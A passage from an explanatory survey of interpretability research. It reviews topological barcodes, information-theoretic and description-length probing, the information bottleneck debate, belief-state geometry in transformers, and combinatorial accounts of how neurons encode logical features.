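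Gardner and colleagues also used the two loops to compute a pair of angles, which gave a position on the torus at each moment. In five of the six groups, this position predicted the cells' firing in the open box better than the rat's actual location did. The torus was still present in five groups during dreaming sleep, when a rat gets no information about location from its surroundings.

In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) later reanalysed the same recordings and found that detecting the torus depends strongly on the number of cells and the timing of their spikes. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a score for how closely a barcode resembles that of an ideal torus. One group of 149 cells scored high, but random subsets of 29 of those cells scored low. Shifting spikes at random by between 100 and 500 milliseconds, depending on the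 group, destroyed the torus while barely affecting the hexagonal pattern of individual cells.

Di Sarra and colleagues also simulated cells that fired independently of one another, and found a similar torus once the cells' firing rates rose and fell with brain rhythms. The torus alone is therefore weak evidence for attractor wiring, though its survival during sleep is better evidence. They add that judging the statistical significance of bars is generally considered an open problem.

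### Classifiers that simplify shapes

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) set the main precedent for artificial networks in *Topology of deep neural networks*. They trained networks to separate two classes, such as five discs and the rest of the square around them, and estimated the Betti numbers of each class after every layer. In a network with three neurons per layer, the number of pieces in the disc class went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1. Across more than 10,000 experiments, nearly every class ended up as a single piece without holes.

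A classifier has to bring each class together, so this end point is less surprising than how the networks reach it. Most of the topological change happened in later layers, and it was faster with ReLU than with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. ReLU can collapse a whole region to a point. Tanh is invertible in exact arithmetic, so applying it can't merge two pieces, and Naitzat and colleagues attribute the merging in tanh networks to rounding errors.

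There may be a simpler explanation. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), the experiments on artificial data used one fixed value of $\varepsilon$. With a fixed value, a layer could appear to merge two pieces just by squeezing them closer together.

### Barcodes from language models

In the grid-cell and classifier studies, researchers had an expected shape to look for. Researchers who study language models rarely do, so they tend to use barcodes as summary statistics.

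Malhotra and colleagues used them to follow fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned four models of one to seven billion weights on helpful conversations, harmless ones or a mixture of both. At each checkpoint they ran the same prompts, collected the activations at the last token, and measured how far the loop bars had moved since the previous checkpoint. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, more of the movement came in the first third of training than random reorderings of the checkpoints would explain.

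Simpler measurements of the same points, such as their average position and overall spread, showed the same early burst but soon returned to baseline. The loop measurement stayed high, and Malhotra and colleagues conclude that it captures something the simpler ones miss. They may be right, but a cloud of this size has hundreds of accidental loops, and some of the remaining movement in the loop measurement could come from those loops forming and disappearing.

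They also report that the three kinds of training data left different topological traces by the end of fine-tuning, but this comparison relies on one run per kind. When they repeated the early stage with three random seeds on three of the models, they couldn't tell the kinds apart (p ≥ 0.92).

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, used barcodes to detect ill-posed questions, which have no valid answer or several, such as "Who won the final?" with no sport or year. They treated the activations of a question's tokens at one layer as a cloud and summarised its barcode in seven numbers, three about pieces and four about loops. A simple classifier on these numbers competed with one that used the activations of seven selected neurons. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight:

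| Task, averaged over eight models | Seven topological numbers | Seven neurons | Best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posed or ill-posed | 78.60% | 75.51% | 54.06% |
| Nine categories | 39.44% | 36.64% | 35.81% |

The neurons did better on three of the eight models in the two-way task. Using only seven neurons keeps the two methods' inputs the same size, but it also weakens the neuron probe, which could normally use thousands of activations.

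A bigger concern is that the topological scores may partly reflect question length. One of the seven numbers is the share of total bar length that belongs to the five longest piece bars. A question with six tokens has only five finite piece bars, so this share is always 100%, and it tends to fall as questions get longer. None of the methods in the comparison used length alone. On the two-way task, the topological scores ranged only from 78.0% to 79.3% across all eight models, while the neuron scores ranged from 66.5% to 83.6%. The models could share a common shape for ill-posed questions, but length would give equally even scores because it hardly varies between models.

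In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning instead of activations. They used a separate text model to convert each reasoning step into a vector, and compared three prompting methods, which arrange the steps as a chain, a tree or a graph. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 67% with chains, 75.5% with trees and 79% with graphs, and the average number of loops was 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70 respectively.

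Li and colleagues' results do not show that loops improve reasoning. The researchers added each step's position in its chain, tree or graph to its vector before computing the barcodes, so some of the difference in loops may come from this encoding of position. They also acknowledge that loops predict accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time spent.

### What topology makes possible, and why few researchers use it

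Topology clearly made one question more tractable, namely whether two representations with no coordinates in common have the same shape. A barcode depends only on the distances between points within a cloud, so rotating the activations doesn't change it. Gardner and colleagues could therefore compare rats without matching up their neurons, and Naitzat and colleagues could compare successive layers. A later section describes a similar comparison between networks trained on modular addition. Researchers can also compare two tables of distances directly, but only if both tables cover the same inputs, which barcodes don't require. Agreement between barcodes is still limited evidence, as the scrambled week example shows.

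A common complaint is that these methods take too much computation. Finding loops requires considering triangles between points, and 250 points form about 2.6 million possible triangles, while 10,000 points form about 167 billion. By comparison, researchers can train sparse autoencoders on billions of activation vectors. The best reply is that a few hundred well-chosen points may be enough. Malhotra and colleagues ran their whole study, including the fine-tuning, on one workstation.

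Connected pieces take much less computation than loops. The lengths of their finite bars are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that joins all the points. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose the layers at which to add a steering vector. It takes the difference between the two activations for each pair of contrasting examples, then picks the layers where these differences form the longest tree. The paper compares this choice with an earlier selection method on five models, steering one, two or three layers at a time.

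The variant that scales every difference to length 1 won 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four, while the standard version won seven and lost seven. These results fit poorly with Nguyen and colleagues' argument that the size of the differences matters. A third method, which tests layers by steering them, raised the average probability of the intended answer to 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the standard version, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. The tree takes little compute partly because it leaves out the loops, and its total length measures spread, which is closer to geometry than to topology.

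A more serious complaint is that a barcode doesn't identify a mechanism. It doesn't show which inputs lie on a loop, what position on the loop means, or which attention head uses that position. The grid-cell research answers this complaint best, because Gardner and colleagues used the bars to derive angles and then related the angles to the firing of individual cells. Researchers could do the same for a loop in a language model, then change the angle and check whether the output changes accordingly. None of the language-model studies described here did this.

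Interventions are rare for a related reason. A researcher has to set an activation to a particular value, and a barcode doesn't supply one. Steering along the weekday circle, for instance, needs the coordinates that topology discards. Jiang and colleagues did steer two models towards acknowledging that a question was ill-posed, and got acceptable responses 51% of the time, compared with 27% for a method based on seven neurons. But they used topology only to choose which earlier examples to average, and the intervention was an ordinary steering vector.

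Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), including Hermansen and Dunn from the grid-cell study, instead changed how a representation is trained. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, they added a penalty that pushes each unit to respond to inputs that lie close together, and each input to activate units that respond similarly. Unlike a sparsity penalty, which limits how many inputs a unit responds to, this penalty limits which inputs it responds to. They proved that, under a condition that held approximately in their experiments, a low enough penalty forces the inputs and the units to have nearly the same barcode. For example, if the inputs form a circle, the units have to divide that circle into arcs.

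With the penalty being tested, every unit became selective for a range of angles on images of a rotated digit 6, compared with 63% under a sparsity penalty and 44% with neither. With two digits, 3 and 7, some runs merged the two circles into one and no longer distinguished the digits, although the result was just as coherent. In a very small language model trained with the tested penalty, a Claude model judged about 88 of 256 word-embedding units interpretable, compared with none in a version trained without it. That experiment did not include a comparison with a sparsity penalty, and the language model had a vocabulary of only 2,000 words.

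## Information theory: what a representation contains and what it must contain

Mutual information, the central quantity of information theory, measures how much a layer's activations reveal about something else, such as a word's part of speech. Like a barcode, it doesn't change when the cloud of activations is rotated. It also stays the same under any other invertible change, even one that splits the cloud and rearranges the pieces. Mutual information gives an exact answer to the question of what a layer contains, but that answer is much less useful than researchers hoped.

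### Counting bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

Suppose half the words in a text are nouns, a quarter are verbs and a quarter are adjectives. The entropy of the part of speech is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Now suppose a neuron $R$ fires for nouns and for nothing else. When it fires, no uncertainty remains. When it doesn't, the word is equally likely to be a verb or an adjective, which leaves 1 bit. Each case occurs half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty, $H(T \mid R)$, is 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the reduction:

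$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

When $R$ is thousands of coordinates instead of one neuron, nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probability of every label given every possible activation. But a probe gives an upper bound. If it assigns label $t$ the probability $q(t \mid r)$, its loss, the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$, is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T)$ minus the loss is at most the mutual information.

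In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complicated, because it gives the tightest lower bound on how much information a representation contains about the property being probed. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that a good score reflects the network and not the probe's own learning.

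They tried this on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without BERT's activations and 0.23 bits with them. But fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores context, reduced it to 0.39 bits on its own.

### Why the sentence contains as much as the network

A theorem caused more trouble than these numbers did. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on $S$ can increase its information about $T$:

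$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues argued that they don't contain less either. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. The two amounts are therefore equal whatever the network has learned, even if its weights are random. This means a perfect probe would measure how much grammatical information the language contains, rather than anything about the network.

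In six of the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues studied, BERT's activations appeared to contain slightly less information about part of speech than fastText vectors did. This is impossible, because the activations identify the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract all the information, so their scores partly measured how easy it was to extract. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not offer one.

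### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had proposed something close to such a definition two months earlier. Its motivating example is an encrypted message intercepted from an opponent. The message has high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

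They therefore limit the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. Each predictor $f$ turns an input $x$ into probabilities for $y$, and the uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family achieves:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

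The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input. This quantity, called V-information or usable information, equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor. With a smaller family of predictors, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can increase usable information. For example, decrypting the message raises its usable information from almost nothing to a great deal.

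A network layer can also increase the information that a linear probe can use. For example, two random bits together determine whether they differ, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about the answer. A linear probe on the two bits can only guess, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. A layer that computes the answer and writes it along a direction raises the usable information to 1 bit. Linear probes did badly on disc colours in OthelloGPT because colour is the same kind of combination of bits.

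Xu and colleagues also proved that for linear predictors with errors of a fixed spread, V-information is proportional to $R^2$. The $R^2$ of a linear probe is therefore already a measure of usable information. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For well-behaved families of predictors, the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, whereas one popular estimator of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size.

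When we measure usable information, a layer no longer has a single information content. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information and low usable information, so the result depends on which decoders we allow. Linear decoders are a reasonable default for transformers, whose attention heads and neurons all begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the network can process those sums through several more layers, so linear decoders may miss information that it can use.

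### Charging for the effort

Description-length probing allows powerful probes but penalizes their complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, this would take $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits, which is the probe's ordinary loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice needs additional bits to convey it.

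One way is to send its weights. In the variational code, each weight has a distribution instead of an exact value, so Alice saves bits on weights that don't need to be precise. If $\alpha$ is the distribution they agreed on beforehand and $\beta$ is the one after training, the total is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\big[\ell(w)\big],$$

where the KL divergence is the cost of the weights and $\ell(w)$ is the number of bits the labels take with a probe whose weights are $w$. The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat:

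$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the number of bits that block $j$ of $S$ takes with the probe trained on all the blocks before it. This code is short when a probe can learn the pattern from few examples.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 950,000 English words and their parts of speech. For comparison they used a control task by Hewitt and Liang, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag. A probe can only learn those tags by memorising them. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

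| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags. A word's random tag depends only on the word, while its real tag can also depend on context. But memorising the random tags took a much larger probe. After training removed unnecessary neurons, the two hidden layers had 33 and 49 neurons left for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

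The method also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which mutual information can't do. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random matrices, accuracy on a larger set of part-of-speech labels fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

Both repairs turn an uninformative question into a tractable one, but they measure how hard it is for a probe that somebody designed to extract a pattern. A pattern that is easy for this probe to extract could be hard for the rest of the network to use, or the reverse.

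### The information bottleneck dispute

A few years earlier, difficulties with measuring mutual information had already undermined a much more ambitious claim. The physicist and computer scientist Naftali Tishby helped devise the information bottleneck, a method from 1999 for compressing an input $X$ into a summary $Z$ that still predicts a target $Y$. It minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much prediction is worth relative to compression. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deep networks do this on their own. In small classifiers, each layer's information about the label rose quickly at the start of training. Its information about the input then fell slowly over a much longer period. They attributed this compression phase to the randomness of the training procedure and argued that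 it was the reason networks do well on new data.

The information was estimated by sorting each neuron's activation into 30 bins between −1 and 1. The neurons used tanh, which flattens out near those limits. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron weighted sums of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The outputs are 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96, which fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training makes the weights four times as large, all four outputs exceed 0.96 and share the top bin. The estimate falls to zero, even though the outputs still differ and no information has been lost.

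Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested the claim in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found compression with tanh but generally not with ReLU, which doesn't flatten out for large inputs. Networks that didn't compress could still do well on new data, and compression also appeared when the researchers removed the randomness from training. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv objected that better estimates would reveal compression in ReLU networks too.

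*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, explained much of the disagreement. In a network without noise, the true mutual information between input and activations is generally either constant or infinite, so it can't fall gradually during training. When Goldfeld's group added noise to make the quantity meaningful, it fell as activations gathered into tight clusters by class.

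The clustering part of the account still holds, and it fits the later finding by Naitzat and colleagues that classifiers merge each class into one piece. Saxe and colleagues also found that networks can compress the irrelevant part of an input even while their total information about the input rises. But little evidence still supports the claim that networks in general go through a compression phase, or that they need one to generalise.

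### What an optimal predictor has to distinguish

The bottleneck dispute was about what networks discard. Information theory also covers what they must keep to predict well, and it is the only tradition here that can establish this before anyone looks inside a network. The answer comes from computational mechanics, originally a theory of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. If two pasts lead to different probabilities for the future, an optimal predictor has to distinguish them, even if both give the same probabilities for the next token.

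The theory describes a source of text as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that emits a 0, a 1 and then a new random bit, in an endless cycle. It has three hidden states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, in which the next token is a 0, a 1 and a random bit, respectively.

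Someone who sees only the tokens has to work out which state the machine is in. The belief state $\eta$ is the list of probabilities for the hidden states given the text so far. (The word implies nothing about conviction.) Write $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ for the probability that the machine in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

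where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

| Text so far | Probabilities of $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The empty text and "1 0" give the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs, which lead to different predictions one step later. If the next token is a 1, the probability of another 1 after it is 1/3 in one case and 1/2 in the other. A model that stored only next-token probabilities could not distinguish the two cases.

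With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some processes, including Mess3, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, because each token shrinks the triangle into a smaller region and the updates repeat inside the results of earlier ones. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would hold this fractal in its residual stream, in a form that a linear map could recover. This was a prediction about usable information, since by the data-processing inequality any activations that preserve the text contain the belief in principle.

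They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to find the plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the beliefs. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief was paired with which text, the regression mapped all the activations to the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

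In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the process can't show whether the model stores more than its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The comparison favours beliefs somewhat, since the regression had selected the representations to fit beliefs. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all layers.

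### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this on Mess3. Its attention head approximates the belief at position $d$ as

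$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big],$$

which starts from the probabilities without any text and adds a separate correction for each token $z_s$. The corrections point towards the corners of a triangle, and the attention weights shrink by a constant factor with distance, 0.55 per token in their main example. This sum ignores how tokens combine, so it produces a different fractal from the correct one. The MLP then turns it into something close to the true belief geometry.

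### Many hidden variables at once

Natural text presumably depends on many hidden variables. A joint belief about even eight variables with three states each would need $3^8 - 1 = 6{,}560$ dimensions, more than the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has. Keeping a separate belief about each variable would need only 16 dimensions in total.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions and separate beliefs in 10. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that a joint belief would have needed.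 The dimensions for different processes were also nearly at right angles to each other. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs inaccurate, models still learned separate beliefs first and only later expanded into more dimensions.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. They replaced the part of the activation that represented the belief about one agent with its counterpart from another sequence, which moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implied. This method did not steer every process they tried.

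### Belief states in large language models

All these transformers were small and learned from artificial sequences. Belief states are harder to look for in ordinary language models because nobody knows the hidden states of English. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, for groups of dictionary features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. If the shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

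Levinson's best example appears to represent grammatical person, and steering it worked better than steering any other group. But the steering worked only for points near the corners, where one state dominates, and failed in the interior, where a mixture of states should matter most. The evidence is still weak, because steering also worked moderately well on the random groups.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided the problem by adding a known hidden variable. Jerpelea steered a language model along one of eight directions as it wrote ordinary-looking text, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction switched to any of the other seven, scored 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes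 from recognising the current direction, and only the difference of 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, by prompting ordinary language models with hidden Markov sequences. They gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them new, and trained linear probes on the last quarter of each string. The best layer's $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes. Changing the belief in the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions to match.

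These scores need a careful baseline because, for three of the four families of processes, the researchers could decode surprisingly accurate beliefs even from activations on strings with little or no hidden structure. Decoding was usually more accurate on real sequences, by a margin that roughly followed the theory. The interventions are also ambiguous, because next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so changing one changes the other. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the part of the belief that doesn't determine next-token probabilities affects later predictions.

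A model could also predict such sequences from recent tokens alone, without tracking beliefs. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model and found that it did roughly this. Its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. In 12 pre-trained models, no single algorithm explained the predictions in every setting.

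The two accounts may be closer than they seem. The attention head that Piotrowski and colleagues described also adds up contributions from recent tokens, and this sum can approximate the correct belief when the influence of past tokens fades quickly. Processes in which that influence lasts longer would better distinguish the two accounts.

### Choosing a dictionary by its length

A belief has some value at every token, so it is never "off" the way a feature for Arabic script can be. Shai and colleagues suggest that this may be why some entries in sparse autoencoders are active so often. It is also a reason to doubt that sparsity should be the main standard for a good dictionary. Sparsity alone tends to favour ever larger dictionaries, such as the one with over a hundred entries for "the".

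Description length offers another standard. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations. The sender has to specify which entries are active and how strongly. If $k$ of $m$ entries are active, all combinations are equally likely, and each strength takes 8 bits, one activation costs

$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k} + 8k \text{ bits}.$$

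A dictionary of 16,384 entries with 50 active costs about 886 bits. One of 1,048,576 entries with 40 active costs about 961. If both reconstruct the activation equally well, the larger dictionary is sparser but gives a longer description, because picking an entry from a longer list takes more bits. Sending the dictionary itself would widen the gap. (A later section applies the same accounting to a network's weights.)

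Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Dictionaries of substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than dictionaries of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. People would also choose this sort of middle level, but digits are a much easier case than language-model activations. The result also depends on how much reconstruction error one accepts and how precisely one records the strengths.

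Even the shortest dictionary might not consist of the parts the network uses, since a compact description of activations can include patterns that no later computation uses. The same objection applies to mutual information, V-information and probe code lengths, which measure the information present whether or not the network uses it. In pre-trained language models, for example, Dai and colleagues found that probes could read information about the prediction algorithm from early layers, but only an intervention could reveal that later computation bypassed it.

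## Combinatorics: codes, counting and the cost of finding circuits

Barcodes, probes and mutual information all describe activations, so their results depend on which inputs the researcher runs. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections, lets researchers start from the weights instead. They ask which neurons take part in a feature and how many such groups one layer can hold, rather than where the feature's vector points.

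Suppose a layer has 16 neurons and each feature uses four of them. There are 1,820 possible sets of four. If no two features may share a neuron, only four features fit. If two features may share at most one neuron, 20 fit, and if they may share at most two, 140 fit. A little overlap therefore lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons, as in superposition.

### Reading codes from the signs of the weights

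In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that networks compute logical functions with groups of this kind, an idea they call feature channel coding. To compute the AND of two binary inputs, $x_i$ and $x_j$, the network connects both to the same group of neurons, which is the code for that AND. Each neuron in the group computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

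Take a network with three neurons and two clauses, $A = x_1 \wedge x_2$ and $B = x_3 \wedge x_4$, where $\wedge$ means AND. The code for A is neurons 1 and 2, and the code for B is neurons 2 and 3, so the clauses share neuron 2:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 1), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4 - 1)$$

The next layer averages the neurons in each code and treats the clause as true if the average is above 0.75.

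| Inputs that are on | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (shared) | $a_3$ | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The network is right whenever at most two inputs are on. With three on, the shared neuron reaches 2, and B looks true although $x_4$ is off. Longer codes solve the problem. If each clause has four neurons and the clauses still share only one, the average for B in the last row falls to 0.5, and the network is right for all 16 combinations of inputs.

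Adler and colleagues looked for such codes in trained networks. One had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and a single output, and learned a formula that is true when at least one of eight pairs of inputs is on. Its weights looked random at first. The researchers then read them as follows:

1. Keep only the neurons with a positive weight to the output, whose firing is evidence for "true".
2. Put the columns of weights for paired inputs next to each other.
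3. For each pair, list the neurons to which both inputs have positive weights.

After this sorting, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. The code for $x_3 \wedge x_{11}$ had six neurons, two of which (neurons 0 and 4) were also in the code for $x_0 \wedge x_4$. Turning on $x_3$ and $x_4$ therefore produces some false evidence, but neuron 3 also fires, and its negative output weight offsets it.

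Step 2 uses the formula the method is supposed to find. To recover the formula from the weights alone, the researchers matched each input with the other input whose column of weights was most similar, ignoring signs. When the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well, this almost always recovered every pair. It worked partly because the researchers knew each input had exactly one partner.

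Adler and colleagues trained a network on formulas such as "($a$ or $b$) and ($c$ or $d$)". They expected the first layer to compute the ORs, but the signs showed that the network had learned the equivalent "not (neither $a$ nor $b$, or neither $c$ nor $d$)".

They report complete interpretations of networks for formulas without negated inputs and of a network that detects four consecutive ones in a string of 128 bits. "Complete" overstates the second result, because a classifier using only the extracted codes gave false alarms on 6.8% of negative strings and missed 7.7% of positive ones, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the network itself.

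### A count that predicts failure

The same researchers used counting to explain when training breaks down. They gave networks with 32 inputs more and more clauses of four variables each. About half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the input weights to those neurons were positive. A network with $j$ neurons and $\ell$ inputs therefore has about $j\ell/4$ positive weights available for codes. Each neuron in a clause's code uses four of them, so if there are $k$ clauses, the average code has

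$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

neurons. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the average is two, and the trained networks matched it closely. Errors began to accumulate at about this point for all three network sizes. Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks had no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit.

These networks failed at about one clause per neuron, so they didn't compute more features than they had neurons. They also had only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a researcher would first have to decode the previous layer, and Adler and colleagues have no general algorithm for this.

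The restriction to Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, is more serious. Language models use continuous quantities, such as the character count in a line, and keeping only the signs discards most of the information about them. Even on Boolean tasks, the codes may not be short. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network trained to compute ANDs, in which reading out each AND requires combining a large share of the neurons.

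### How many features a layer can compute

If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store exponentially many of them in nearly orthogonal directions. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that computing new features takes many more neurons than storing the same number.

Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of $m'$ ANDs in any order, with only the weights determining which list. If the weights take up $B$ bits, they can specify at most $2^B$ different networks. The same $m'$ ANDs can appear in $m'!$ orders, and each order is a different function. Therefore

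$$B \ge \log_2(m'!) \approx m' \log_2 m' - 1.44\,m'.$$

For a network with a few $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, this limits $m'$ to the order of $n^2/\log n$. A similar bound holds for networks that are wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, if that fraction is less than one half. The proof for that case uses functions that disagree on so many inputs that no single network can approximate two of them. Error-correcting codes keep messages apart in the same way.

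An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and about 176 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights contain 2.8 billion bits, enough for at most 110 million ANDs, or nearly 8,000 per neuron. A trained layer could compute far fewer.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any such list of ANDs without error, provided at most two inputs are on. For $m'$ ANDs, it needs about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, times an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, a network of this design that is 14,336 neurons wide could compute roughly 560,000 ANDs.

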